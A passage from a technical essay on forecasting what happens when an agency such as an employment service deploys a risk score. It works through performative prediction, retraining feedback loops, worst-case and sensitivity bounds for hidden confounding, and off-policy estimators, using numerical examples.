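The addition can be a measurement. Suppose there are variables Z that carry all of the score's influence, so that among people with the same X and Z, outcomes are distributed the same way whether or not the score is in use. (X here includes the group.) Boeken and colleagues call X and Z together a *domain pivot*. Z usually consists of the decision and its confounders, which are the variables that influence both the decision and the outcome. The agency needs records of Z and outcomes from before deployment, and measurements of Z, without outcomes, under deployment. Then

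E_post[Y | x] = Σ P_post(z | x) · E_pre[Y | x, z],

where the sum runs over the values of Z. Averaging this over the mix of clients and subtracting the old average gives the deployment effect. As before, the old records must contain every combination of X and Z that will occur after deployment. If Z is the decision alone, this is the formula from the last section applied to averages, with a measured allocation model in place of a supposed one.

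The formula assumes that Z carries all of the score's influence on the outcome. If some of it takes another path, two models can give the same values for every measurement but different outcomes, as Boeken and colleagues show. For example, a caseworker who sees a high score might put less effort into a client's job search, whatever programme the client is on, and records of programme places would not show this. Testing for such paths requires outcomes from after deployment, so before then an agency has to argue from what it knows about how the office works.

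The earlier forecast went wrong because caseworkers knew which clients had a former employer who might take them back, but never wrote it down. Including confounders like this in Z can repair the forecast. If the intake form had a box for it, and the service measured how caseworkers with a score treat clients with and without a tick, the formula would give the right rate whichever clients the caseworkers preferred. The score would not have to use the box, but the service would have to wait for at least a year of outcomes for clients whose forms included it.

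To estimate the effect, Boeken and colleagues use *repeated regression*. The analyst first uses the old records to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from X and Z. She then uses it to predict the missing outcome of each person whose X and Z she has measured under deployment. The average of these predictions is the forecast for everyone. To get a forecast for each kind of person, she fits a second regression of the predicted outcomes on X alone. The method works with any type of regression, but errors in the first regression carry over into the forecast.

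The paper's worked example uses simulated people with a single feature, evenly spread between 0 and 1. A higher feature value makes a bad outcome more likely, and about half the people have one. A score trained on these data raises an alarm for everyone whose risk is above one half, and the alarm leads to an action that removes the risk completely. Bad outcomes fall from about 1/2 to about 1/33, and the estimated deployment effect is −0.47. The logistic curve printed in the paper is too shallow to produce these figures. It implies an effect of −0.28, whereas the reported figures fit a curve more than twenty times as steep.

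The example also lacks overlap, because nobody in the simulation receives the action before deployment. The old records therefore contain no outcomes under the action, and the first regression cannot estimate the action's effect from them. The figure of −0.47 is right for the simulation, but a real agency could reach it only by estimating the effect from another source, perhaps a pilot.

Some agencies also lack outcomes for many of the people in their records. A child protection office, for instance, may learn about abuse mainly in the families it investigates. Boeken and colleagues extend their result to such records, under two further conditions. Z must also account for which outcomes the office sees, and the office must have recorded outcomes for at least some cases of every kind in the forecast. If the office never learns what happened to the families it screened out, the method can't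 forecast for them.

### Asking staff what they would do

Boeken and colleagues suggest a way to measure, before a risk score is deployed, how doctors would use it. One doctor sees the patient's details and the score, and writes down the treatment she would prescribe. A second doctor, who has not seen the score, chooses the treatment the patient actually receives. The hospital learns what its doctors would do with the score without letting it affect anyone's care.

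An employment service could try this on a few weeks' worth of new clients without waiting a year for their outcomes, because the outcome rates come from the old records. Suppose caseworkers who see the score would give places to 25% of high-risk clients and 10% of low-risk clients, whereas following the ranking would mean giving places to 40% of high-risk clients and no low-risk clients. Both allocations fill the same number of places. With the helpful programme, LTU would be 56.25% among high-risk clients and 29.5% among low-risk clients, or 40.2% overall. The new policy would then reduce LTU by half as much as the service expected when it assumed full compliance.

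An agency that already uses a score can ask staff to write down what they would decide before they see the score, then make the real decision after seeing it. This lets the agency measure how staff decide without the score while keeping it in use, and it requires only one professional per case.

Boeken and colleagues offer no evidence on how closely stated intentions match real decisions, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Stating an intention doesn't use up a real place, so caseworkers may hand out more places than exist unless the service gives them a realistic quota. A caseworker who works only from the file can't act on what comes up in an interview, so her choices will depend less on private knowledge than real choices would. She also meets no client who might object to the course, and no manager will ask her later why she ignored the score. Careful design can reduce some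 of these differences, for example by having both caseworkers attend the interview.

A harder problem is that staff may use the score differently as they gain experience with it. In a short study the score is new, and people may pay it unusual attention. After six months they may have stopped looking at it, or have learned which clients it gets wrong. Intentions collected before deployment can't reflect this experience, so they are best treated as an estimate of behavior in the first months. Even so, measured intentions seem a better basis for a forecast than full compliance, the usual assumption in this literature's simulated policies.

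### Agencies that already use a score

An agency may also want to replace one score with another. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when records collected under an old score are enough to forecast outcomes under a new one. They treat the score itself as the treatment, and the quantity to learn is

M(x, r) = E[Y | X = x, do(R = r)],

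the average outcome for people with features x if the agency gave them score r. Once the agency knows M, it can insert the scores from any new formula and read off the forecast. It needs no record of decisions and doesn't have to know how the score affects people. In schools, for example, high expectations tend to improve pupils' performance, which psychologists call the *Pygmalion effect*. M would include any such effect of a dropout score on teachers, along with the effect of a place in a prevention programme.

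The agency needs a record of the old scores, because an analyst who predicts outcomes from features alone will make errors when the scores change. If the score R adds α · R to the outcome, her average squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between old and new scores. With α = 0.5 and scores that typically change by 0.2, this adds an error of about 0.1 in the outcome.

Recording the scores is not enough, because a fixed formula normally computes the score from a person's features. Everyone with the same features has the same score, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the score. Suppose that outcomes follow Y = x + 0.5r, where x is a feature and r is the score, and that the old formula was r = x. The records then fit Y = 1.5x perfectly, and they fit Y = 1.5r just as well. If a new formula gives everyone a score of zero, a person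 with x = 1 will have an outcome of 1, but the first equation predicts 1.5 and the second predicts 0. This is a failure of overlap, since nobody with x = 1 ever had a score other than 1.

Human discretion can solve the problem if the score affects outcomes only through decisions and people with the same features sometimes received different decisions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that this variation in decisions is enough. The agency can then use the formula from the last section, with its usual assumptions, even though the score is fixed. The problem remains where the score dictates the decision or influences people in some other way, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the agency can still learn M from the scores.

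The simplest case is one where the scores that staff see contain random noise. People with the same features then get different scores by chance, and comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the score. This requires no assumption about the form of the effect, but it works only for new scores that the old system sometimes gave to such people. The noise that some systems add to protect privacy has no upper limit, so in principle it covers any new score, while noise within a narrow band covers only small changes. Many agencies would be unwilling to randomise scores, and some may not be allowed to, because the noise affects how people are treated. A lender that did so, for example, would in effect be setting interest rates partly at random.

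A fixed score can also be informative if its formula is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a score *overparameterised*. Suppose outcomes follow Y = ax + br, where a and b are unknown, and the score is r = x² + x. Substituting gives Y = (a + b)x + bx². The x² term can only have come from the score, so its coefficient gives b, and subtracting b from the coefficient of x gives a. If the score were r = x, an analyst could recover only the sum a + b from the records. The general result requires that the effects of features and score add up, that the score's effect is linear, and that the direct effect of the features belongs to a class of functions too simple to reproduce the score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find this plausible because modern machine learning models are often more complex than the relation they describe.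 It seems a strong assumption for an agency to make. If the risk of LTU itself curves with age, the analyst may mistake the curve for an effect of the score and could not detect the mistake from the data.

The last situation arises when the agency sorts people into categories, as the Austrian plan would have done. Clients just above a cutoff are very similar to clients just below it, so a sudden jump in LTU at the cutoff shows the effect of the category. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*. To apply the result to clients far from the cutoff, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the features have a smooth effect and that each category changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. The second assumption is doubtful for job seekers, since high-risk clients in the Swiss records stood to gain the most from the best programmes. Without it, the forecast holds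 only near the cutoff, so the agency can predict the effect of moving the cutoff by a few points but not of redesigning the whole policy.

Competition for places is a problem in all three situations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that one person's score does not affect another person's outcome. But if a service ranks its clients and has 100 places, a higher score for one client can mean that another loses a place. A client with a score of 0.6 might get a place under the old formula but not under a new formula that gives many people 0.7. Forecasts based on decisions avoid this problem because the allocation model can account for the number of places.

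Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on census data about income. They kept real people's features, such as age, education and occupation, and generated artificial outcomes that depended on both the features and a score. The scores in the training data came from a model fitted to the real data, while a model trained on shuffled data produced very different scores for the test data. They then compared forecasts that used the past scores as an input with forecasts that ignored them, each based on 200,000 records.

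With a fixed linear score, including the scores made the forecasts worse. The fitted model assigned the features' entire effect to the score, so it failed badly once the scores changed, however weak their real effect was. Forecasts that ignored the scores had smaller errors, although these grew with the score's effect. The result reversed when the researchers added even a little noise to the scores, added squared terms to the scoring formula, or rounded the scores. Forecasts that included the scores were then as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new score. But with only 5,000 records, the errors grew as the new scores moved further from the old ones, and the researchers recommend changing a score gradually.

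The artificial outcomes were constructed to meet these conditions, so the experiment shows that ordinary regression can exploit them when they hold. It provides no evidence that they hold in a real agency. The failure with the fixed linear score is probably the more useful finding in practice, because an analyst might add past scores to a model as a routine precaution.

Few agencies could try any of this today, because the necessary records are rare. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 60 million rows of German labour market data from 1975 to 2017. The paper presents this analysis only as an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

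### Deploying, observing and retraining

Much of the machine learning research on performativity does not use causal forecasts. Its standard procedure is to deploy a model, observe what happens, retrain the model on the new data and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the theory of this procedure in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the subject as a cycle of fitting a model and then encountering the shift its deployment causes.

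Let θ be the model's parameters and P_θ the distribution of features and outcomes after the model is deployed. Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its *performative risk*, its average prediction error on P_θ. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of any model on P_θ, so that retraining on P_θ would return the same model.

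Their example of a biased coin shows that these are different. Each person has a feature X of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the outcome with probability 1/2 + θX. Suppose, for illustration, that the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. If the first model has θ = 0.2, the next two have 0.24 and 0.248, and the sequence approaches 0.25. At θ = 0.25 the model is stable and exactly right, since it predicts the outcome for 75% of people with X = +1 and 75% of them have it.

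The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts 83% for people with X = +1, but 77% of them have the outcome. Although its predictions are off, their average squared error is lower because using the model pushes outcome rates closer to 0% or 100%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

Suppose the outcome is long-term unemployment. If the model made the same prediction for everyone (θ = 0), the rate for people with X = +1 would be 70%. The stable model raises it to 75% and the optimal model to 77%. Both models do well by the theory's standards but harm the clients who were already at higher risk. An employment service has a different aim, since it would accept worse predictions in return for less unemployment.

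Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat parts) and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. Let ε be a limit on how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in θ, γ the minimum curvature of the error function, and β a limit on how quickly its slope changes. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The stable and optimal models are then at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the error changes with the data.

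If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to the employment office, the office helps all its clients whenever the predicted risk is at least one half, and the help always works. The new data contain no long-term unemployment, so the retrained model predicts a risk of zero. The office then stops helping, all its clients become long-term unemployed, and the next model predicts a risk of one, which restarts the cycle.

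The same thing happens in the simulation by Boeken and colleagues. After the alarm has protected the people at high risk, a model retrained on the new data predicts that they are at low risk. The alarms stop and the bad outcomes return. The effect of retraining is +0.47, which cancels the whole benefit of deployment. Boeken and colleagues would instead train each new model to predict the *baseline risk*, the risk people would face if the score were not in use. Repeated regression can estimate this from current data and measurements of how staff would decide without the score. It again needs overlap, so some people above the cutoff must have gone without the action, unless the agency still has its records from before deployment.

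Retraining can also weaken the guarantee on how well a model will perform. Rodemann and colleagues derived upper limits on how much worse a model could do on the whole population than on the sample used to train it, when the sample, the population or both react to its predictions. The limit rises with the share of people in the sample who react, so an agency that helps more of its clients learns less reliably from their data. The first model, fitted before anyone has reacted, has the tightest limit, although later rounds help to estimate how many people react. In a German cohort of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature two weeks later. Even if only these people reacted and the wider population did not change, the limit would be 0.3 units of logistic loss, nearly all of it due to the changes in the sample. This is a weak guarantee, since a score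 that gives everyone a 50% risk has a loss of 0.69.

None of this helps an agency decide whether to deploy its first score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, point out that an agency can observe the distribution under a model only after deploying it. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never provide evidence against it, even if another model would do better. Boeken and colleagues add that the 2020 theory doesn't include a state in which no score is in use, so it can't express the effect of deploying one.

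A more cautious version of this approach limits the damage along the way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a threshold so strict that it can cause no errors, and relax it in steps. Their example is a lender that at first sends every application to a human reviewer and then begins to accept low-risk applicants automatically. In each round, the lender looks for the loosest threshold that satisfies

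observed loss + margin for sampling error + τ · (change in threshold) ≤ α.

Here α is the highest loss the lender will tolerate, and τ (unrelated to the deployment effect above) accounts for how people react to the change. Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, the loss stays below α in every round and ends close to α. They confirmed this in a simulation with real credit data, in which applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them accepted.

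An employment service could use the procedure to limit some kinds of error, such as the share of clients whom an automatic rule excludes from a programme and who then become long-term unemployed. This share is zero if the rule excludes nobody, so the service has a safe threshold to start from. It could not use the procedure to limit the LTU rate itself, because some clients become long-term unemployed under any threshold. The guarantee holds only if τ is at least as large as people's true sensitivity to the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the problem, but before a first deployment the service would have to assume how people will react to the rule.

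## Bounds on the forecast when records omit what staff know

The forecast of 39.6% assumes that the programme lowers a high-risk client's risk of long-term unemployment (LTU) from 60% to 45%. But the records could show the same two rates if the programme did nothing and caseworkers gave the places to clients who were keener to work. Suppose half of the high-risk clients are keen to work. With or without a place, 45% of the keen clients and 72% of the others become long-term unemployed. If all the places go to keen clients, the records show an LTU rate of 45% among high-risk clients with a place and 60% among the rest.

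This kind of hidden confounding can also make a programme look worse than it is, for instance if caseworkers refer people they know to be ill.

### What caseworkers keep out of the file

For *We Would Never Write That Down* (2021), Petersen, Christensen and colleagues observed and interviewed seven caseworkers at a large Danish job centre. The law divided people on cash benefits into two main categories: those who could take a full-time job within three months, and those who first needed help such as training. The caseworkers found these categories too crude and added their own labels, such as "light", "heavy" and "best". A "heavy" client might be mentally ill, addicted or simply hard to help.

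The labels affected caseworkers' decisions. One caseworker who ran a job skills course invited only the "best" people in the second category because they were the most likely to become ready for work. An analyst who compared them with everyone else in the category would therefore overestimate the effect of the course. Another caseworker thought a client was close to breaking point, so she let the client apply for one job a week instead of the two the law required.

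The caseworkers left all of these labels out of the files. Clients have a right to read their files, and the caseworkers feared that a label would outlast the behaviour it described. One had taken over the case of a man whom a colleague called aggressive, and found that he was not. Knowing that the centre planned to predict LTU from its records also made the caseworkers less willing to write down their judgements. Announcing a risk score may therefore make an agency's records worse.

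The study covered only seven caseworkers at one centre. It shows that factors missing from the records can influence decisions, but not how much they distort estimates of a programme's effects. Some of what makes a client "heavy" is also in the file. For example, one caseworker doubted that a man was ready for work because he had not had a job for eight years, which an analyst could also see in the file.

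### The case for trusting rich records

If motivation and health have shaped a person's work history, adjusting for that history may remove most of the confounding. Caliendo, Mahlstedt and Mitnik (2017), in *Unobservable, but Unimportant?*, tested this idea on newly unemployed people in Germany. They had administrative records and measures of personality, attitudes, expectations and social networks, so they could estimate programme effects with and without those measures. According to the working-paper version, Caliendo, Mahlstedt and Mitnik (2014), the measures played a significant role in who joined a programme and who found work, but mostly made no significant difference to the estimated effects once the analysis included detailed work histories.

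Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2017), in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes*, argue that the Swiss records from 2003 contain the same facts about work history, education and the local labour market that caseworkers had when they made their decisions. The records also include each caseworker's rating of the client's employability as low, medium or high. A survey of the caseworkers adds data on their experience and counselling style, which could affect both the use of courses and clients' chances of finding work. Zezulka and Genin rely on the same information to defend unconfoundedness.

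The rating gives a coarse record of the kind of judgement that the Danish caseworkers did not record. About three-quarters of clients were rated "medium", and two medium clients can differ greatly in ways a caseworker would notice.

Later Swiss data have other gaps. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, studied people who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015. Their data included caseworkers' assessments of job search in earlier spells of unemployment, but little on health and nothing on personality, networks or attitude. They cite the German study as a reason to expect little bias, and they found no sign of a problem in a placebo test, which looks for effects where none should exist.

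This evidence makes unconfoundedness a reasonable assumption for average effects in Switzerland. The evidence is weaker for effects on particular kinds of client, which the forecast also needs, and for things a caseworker learns only in a meeting. An agency should therefore work out how wrong its forecast could be if the assumption fails.

### The worst case

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to bound a treatment's effect without assuming anything about how people came to receive it. The method uses the recorded outcomes and allows each missing outcome to take any possible value. In the example, 60% of clients are low-risk and 40% are high-risk. The new policy gives no places to low-risk clients and uses a lottery to give places to 40% of high-risk clients. Staff therefore cannot use private knowledge to choose clients after deployment, and the only uncertainty is about the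 old records.

- *Low-risk clients without a place.* The 80% who had no place before had an LTU rate of 30%. Nobody knows how the other 20% would have done without their places, so their rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The rate for the whole class is at least 0.8 × 30% = 24% and at most 24% + 20% = 44%.
- *High-risk clients without a place.* Here 90% had no place before, and their rate was 60%. The rate for the class is between 0.9 × 60% = 54% and 54% + 10% = 64%.
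- *High-risk clients with a place.* Only 10% had one before, and their rate was 45%. The rate for the class is between 0.1 × 45% = 4.5% and 4.5% + 90% = 94.5%.
- *High-risk clients under the new policy.* With 40% in the programme, the rate is between 0.4 × 4.5% + 0.6 × 54% = 34.2% and 0.4 × 94.5% + 0.6 × 64% = 76.2%.
- *All clients.* The rate is between 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 34.2% = 28.1% and 0.6 × 44% + 0.4 × 76.2% = 56.9%.

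The forecast of 39.6% has become a range from 28% to 57%. That range includes the old rate of 40.8%, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether the policy helps. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, because they would still omit each client's other potential outcome.

Bounds of this kind can never show that reallocating places helps. Any set of records is consistent with a programme that has no effect on anyone, which would leave the LTU rate unchanged, so the old rate always lies within the bounds. An agency has to assume something about its programme or its caseworkers to learn even the direction of the change.

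The bounds on the gender gap are wider still, because the hidden factors may differ between women and men. The forecast gap was 4.8 percentage points, but the worst-case bounds run from 25 points in women's favour to 33 points against them. If staff choose among the high-risk clients instead of drawing lots, the range for overall LTU widens to 20–66%.

If a service assumes that the programme never keeps anyone out of work, the range for overall LTU under the lottery narrows to between 32% and 51%. Overall LTU could still rise or fall, because low-risk clients lose their places and the programme may have helped them a great deal.

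### Limiting the influence of the hidden factor

The worst case allows caseworkers to have chosen almost perfectly by a factor that nobody recorded. A *sensitivity model* limits how strongly that factor could have influenced their decisions. The version that the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 uses odds, meaning the chance of getting a place divided by the chance of not getting one. It requires that

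1/Γ ≤ (odds of a place given the features and the hidden factor) / (odds given the features alone) ≤ Γ.

If Γ (gamma) is 1, the hidden factor makes no difference and unconfoundedness holds. If Γ is 2, knowing the factor could at most double or halve a client's odds of a place. For a high-risk client, whose chance is 10%, that means a chance between about 5% and 18%.

The limit on decisions also limits the missing outcomes. If the factor can change the odds by at most Γ, each type of client makes up between 1/Γ and Γ times as large a share of those without a place as of those with one. Suppose a share r of the clients with a place became long-term unemployed. If the clients without a place had been given one, a share of at most Γ · r would have become long-term unemployed, and at least (1 − r)/Γ would have avoided it. Their LTU rate would therefore have been at most the smaller of Γ · r and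 1 − (1 − r)/Γ and, by the same reasoning, at least the larger of r/Γ and 1 − Γ · (1 − r).

With Γ = 2 and r = 45%, the missing rate lies between 22.5% and 72.5% instead of between 0% and 100%. Using such limits in each step of the worst-case calculation gives these ranges for overall LTU:

| Γ | Lowest LTU | Highest LTU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| 1.1 | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| 1.5 | 35.8% | 44.4% |
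| 2 | 33.8% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 53.4% |
| No limit | 28.1% | 56.9% |

The highest value passes the old rate of 40.8% at Γ ≈ 1.11. Beyond this flip point, the analyst can no longer say that the policy lowers LTU. This is very little confounding, equivalent to a hidden factor that moves a high-risk client's chance of a place between about 9% and 11%. The forecast is fragile because the predicted fall in LTU is only 1.2 points. At the flip point, the programme could still lower a high-risk client's risk by 11 points, but the policy would gain nothing because the low-risk clients who used to get places would each lose a risk reduction of 8 points instead of 5.

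The analyst cannot determine the true value of Γ from the records, but can get a sense of scale by treating a recorded feature as missing and measuring how much it changes the odds. In the example, 16% of all clients had a place but only 10% of high-risk clients did, so knowing the risk class changes the odds by a factor of up to 1.7. A hidden factor with much less influence would be enough to overturn the forecast.

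The Swiss figures allow a rough version of the same check. Among the people whom Knaus and colleagues compared, 12% of those on job search programmes had a low employability rating, against 14% of non-participants. A low rating lowered the odds of taking part by a factor of about 1.2. French-speaking offices handled 8% of participants and 25% of non-participants, a factor of about 3. Neither figure adjusts for other features. The rating seems the better guide to private knowledge, since it records what caseworkers thought of their clients. Its modest influence is reassuring, but an unrecorded feature with similar influence could still reverse a conclusion whose flip point is 1.11.

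The flip point, however, rests on a worst-case assumption about outcomes. To reach it at Γ = 1.11, the hidden factor would have to split high-risk clients on the programme into two nearly equal groups, one with an LTU rate of 95% and the other with a rate of zero. No trait that a caseworker notices predicts unemployment that well. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of Tan's model that gives narrower bounds by also limiting how far the factor can shift treatment effects. An analyst using Tan's original model should report the flip point alongside the benchmarks and state how closely the factor would have to predict outcomes.

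### Risk scores that allow for hidden factors

Hidden confounding can also distort the score itself. Edmonds and colleagues consider scores used to allocate scarce help such as housing. Such a score should estimate a person's chance of a bad outcome without help, but that outcome is recorded only for people who went without it. Suppose caseworkers learn in conversation that some applicants have suffered domestic violence, do not record it, and house those applicants first. The people left unhoused are then less vulnerable on average than housed people with the same survey answers, so a score fitted to the unhoused underestimates the risk of the applicants the caseworkers were most worried about.

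The usual correction, *inverse propensity weighting*, gives each unhelped person a weight of one divided by the estimated chance of going without help. A person with a one-in-four chance counts four times, standing in for three similar people who got help. If a hidden factor influenced decisions, these weights are wrong. Edmonds and colleagues instead look for the score that performs best under the worst weights that satisfy four conditions:

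- The weights scale the unhelped group up to the size of the whole population.
- After weighting, the group has nearly the same mix of recorded features as the whole population.
- The true odds of going without help differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor of Γ.
- The unrecorded information led staff, on average, to help people who were more at risk than their recorded features suggested.

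The second condition rules out weights that the first would allow. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and half of each type went without help. Weights of 2.5 for one type and 1.5 for the other have the right average of 2, but would make the first type 62.5% of the population. (The example in the paper uses weights of 4 and 1⅓, which break the first condition as well.)

The researchers tested the method on 15 public datasets, using 1,500 training and 500 test records from each. These datasets contain outcomes but no allocation decisions, so the researchers invented decisions that depended partly on the outcome. The table compares ordinary weighting with the robust score when Γ matches the strength of the confounding. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual rates, and rank correlation measures how closely a score's ordering matches that of the best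 possible score.

| Largest odds ratio between people with the same features | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, robust | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.146 | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.697 |
| 20 | 0.201 | 0.145 | 0.582 | 0.613 |
| 55 | 0.253 | 0.167 | 0.489 | 0.503 |

The robust score predicts risk levels clearly better but improves the ordering only slightly, and the ordering is what matters to a service that fills places from the top of a list. Under the strongest confounding, a simpler method without the second and fourth conditions had a slightly lower calibration error (0.163), although it ranked people less well. This is an exception to Edmonds and colleagues' statement that their method beats every realistic alternative on all measures when Γ is well chosen.

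An agency that greatly overestimates its hidden confounding will get a less well-calibrated score than one that ignores it. When the invented decisions involved no confounding, ordinary weighting had a calibration error of 0.061, while the robust score had an error of 0.074 with Γ at 2.7 and 0.109 with Γ at 7.4.

The fourth condition needs particular care at an employment office. The Danish caseworker who invited the "best" clients to her course was choosing people with a lower risk than their category suggested, so the condition would push the score in the wrong direction. Edmonds and colleagues allow users to reverse or drop the condition. Either way, the method produces a score rather than a forecast, so the agency still needs bounds on how people would do with the programme.

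### Decisions without precedent

Missing overlap creates the same kind of gap. If a policy would give people a programme that no one in their group has received before, the records don't show what their outcomes would be. Worst-case bounds apply here too, but only to those people. Suppose that caseworkers in the example had never given a place to a high-risk woman, and that the old records are otherwise free of confounding. The old LTU rate is then 41.2%, with a gender gap of 6.7 points, and the existing places are enough for about a third of high-risk clients. If the service assigns those places at random among high-risk clients regardless of gender, LTU among men will be 37.5%. Among women it could be from 34.9% to 51.8%, which puts the overall rate between 36.2% and 44.6%.

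This range is easier to narrow than the one for hidden confounding, because it depends on a single unknown number. The policy lowers overall LTU if the programme reduces a high-risk woman's risk by at least one point. Many managers would accept that assumption because the programme reduces a high-risk man's risk by 15 points, and a small pilot could test it. A regression fitted to the old records would instead estimate that number by extrapolating from other clients, and its output might not show that it had done so.

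Researchers who evaluate programmes often drop people who have no close counterparts in other programmes, which they call trimming. Knaus and colleagues dropped 6,767 of 85,198 people this way. Mascolo and colleagues dropped 5% of the citizens and permanent residents in their data and 12% of the temporary residents, and found no substantial differences between the people they kept and those they dropped. Trimming is reasonable when the aim is to learn whether a programme works, but an employment service can't leave clients out. If it planned to move all of that 12% of temporary residents into programmes where the records include no one like them, the forecast for temporary residents would be uncertain by up to 12 percentage points.

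The alternative is to restrict the policy to decisions that have precedents and leave everyone else's treatment as it was. In the example, all the places go to high-risk men, and there are enough for 90% of them. The service can then forecast a single overall rate of 40.0%, below the old 41.2%. But the gender gap grows from 6.7 to 10.1 points, because high-risk women still get no places. They are excluded only because caseworkers had never sent them to the programme.

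## Estimating the forecast from a finite sample

The forecast of 39.6% used the true rate of long-term unemployment (LTU) for each kind of client under each decision. A real service can only estimate these rates, and an estimate will be poor if few clients of that kind received that decision. Suppose the service in the running example has records of 1,000 clients, whose LTU rates happen to match the true ones.

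| Clients in the records | Number | LTU rate | Chance of this decision, before | Chance of this decision, after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, no place | 480 | 30% | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Low-risk, place | 120 | 25% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| High-risk, no place | 360 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| High-risk, place | 40 | 45% | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The weight is the new chance of the decision divided by the old chance.

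### Three estimators

Machine learning researchers call this task *off-policy evaluation*. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, defines it as estimating the expected outcome under one policy from data collected under a different policy. Here, the allocation model is called the "target policy" and the caseworkers' old practice is called the "behaviour policy".

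The *plug-in* estimator resembles the repeated regression of Boeken and colleagues, with the allocation model in place of measured decisions. The analyst fits a model μ̂(a, x, d) of the chance of LTU to the old records, then averages its predictions for the n clients under the allocation model:

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_d P_post(d | a_i, x_i) · μ̂(a_i, x_i, d).

*Reweighting* adapts the inverse propensity weighting described earlier to a change of policy. It counts each recorded outcome according to how much more or less common its decision will become:

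(1/n) Σ_i w_i · Y_i, where w_i = P_post(d_i | a_i, x_i) / P_pre(d_i | a_i, x_i).

A high-risk client who had a place counts four times, because such clients will get places four times as often. A low-risk client who had a place doesn't count. The weighted number of long-term unemployed is 180 + 144 + 72 = 396 in 1,000, which is again 39.6%. The analyst usually has to estimate the propensity score in the denominator.

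The *doubly robust* estimator makes the plug-in forecast and then corrects it with the weighted prediction errors:

(1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_d P_post(d | a_i, x_i) · μ̂(a_i, x_i, d) + w_i · (Y_i − μ̂(a_i, x_i, d_i)) ].

The analyst forecasts the rate for women by averaging over women only. All three estimators agree in the example because the records contain only four kinds of case, and the analyst can count the cases of each kind. With dozens of features, almost every client is unique, so the outcome model and the propensity model have to generalise from similar clients, and either could be wrong.

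Suppose the outcome model predicts an LTU rate of 55% instead of 45% for high-risk clients with a place. The plug-in forecast becomes 41.2%, which is above the old rate of 40.8%, so the service would reject a policy that lowers the LTU rate. The 40 high-risk clients who had a place had an LTU rate 10 points lower than this model predicts, and each counts four times. The doubly robust correction therefore subtracts 40 × 4 × 10 / 1,000 = 1.6 points, which brings the forecast back to 39.6%.

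Suppose the outcome model is right, but the analyst believes that 20% of high-risk clients used to get places when only 10% did. Reweighting then gives 37.8%, while the doubly robust estimator still gives 39.6%, because the errors of a correct outcome model average to zero in each kind of case, whatever the weights. If both models are wrong in these ways, the doubly robust forecast is 40.4%, and half of the plug-in error remains. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if both are nearly right. The estimator does not protect against hidden confounding, which makes both models wrong.

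The correction works only if the prediction errors are typical of the errors the model would make on new records. A flexible model can fit the noise in its training records, which makes its errors on those records too small. In the extreme case, it reproduces every outcome exactly, the correction is zero, and the doubly robust estimator reduces to the plug-in estimator. *Cross-fitting* prevents this. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts and makes the predictions for each part with models fitted to the other four. No record is then used to train the models that predict its own outcome, but every record still contributes to the final average.

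### How much depends on forty people

The LTU rate of the 40 high-risk clients with a place has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. Under the new policy, these clients represent 160 of every 1,000. This group alone therefore contributes a standard error of 0.16 × 7.9 ≈ 1.3 points to the forecast, which is larger than the predicted gain of 1.2 points.

Some of this error cancels if the service compares the forecast with the old LTU rate in the same records, because the same 40 people contribute to both. The standard error of the predicted gain, from all sources, is then 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from a 1.0-point rise in LTU to a 3.4-point fall. The service would need records of about 3,500 clients for the predicted gain to be twice its standard error.

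As Taufiq explains, the doubly robust estimator uses the same weights, so it also becomes unstable when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. Analysts sometimes cap the weights, which reduces the variance but adds bias. In the example, capping them at 2 and rescaling them so that they still average 1 roughly halves the error that the 40 people contribute. But high-risk clients then count for too little, which lowers the forecast to 39.1% and overstates the gain by about 40%.

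Taufiq proposes a different remedy: weighting each value of the outcome by how much more common it becomes under the new policy. This could help when the outcome is earnings or months out of work. But LTU has only two values, so estimating the weights amounts to estimating the LTU rate itself, and the method would gain little.

### Writing a policy as probabilities

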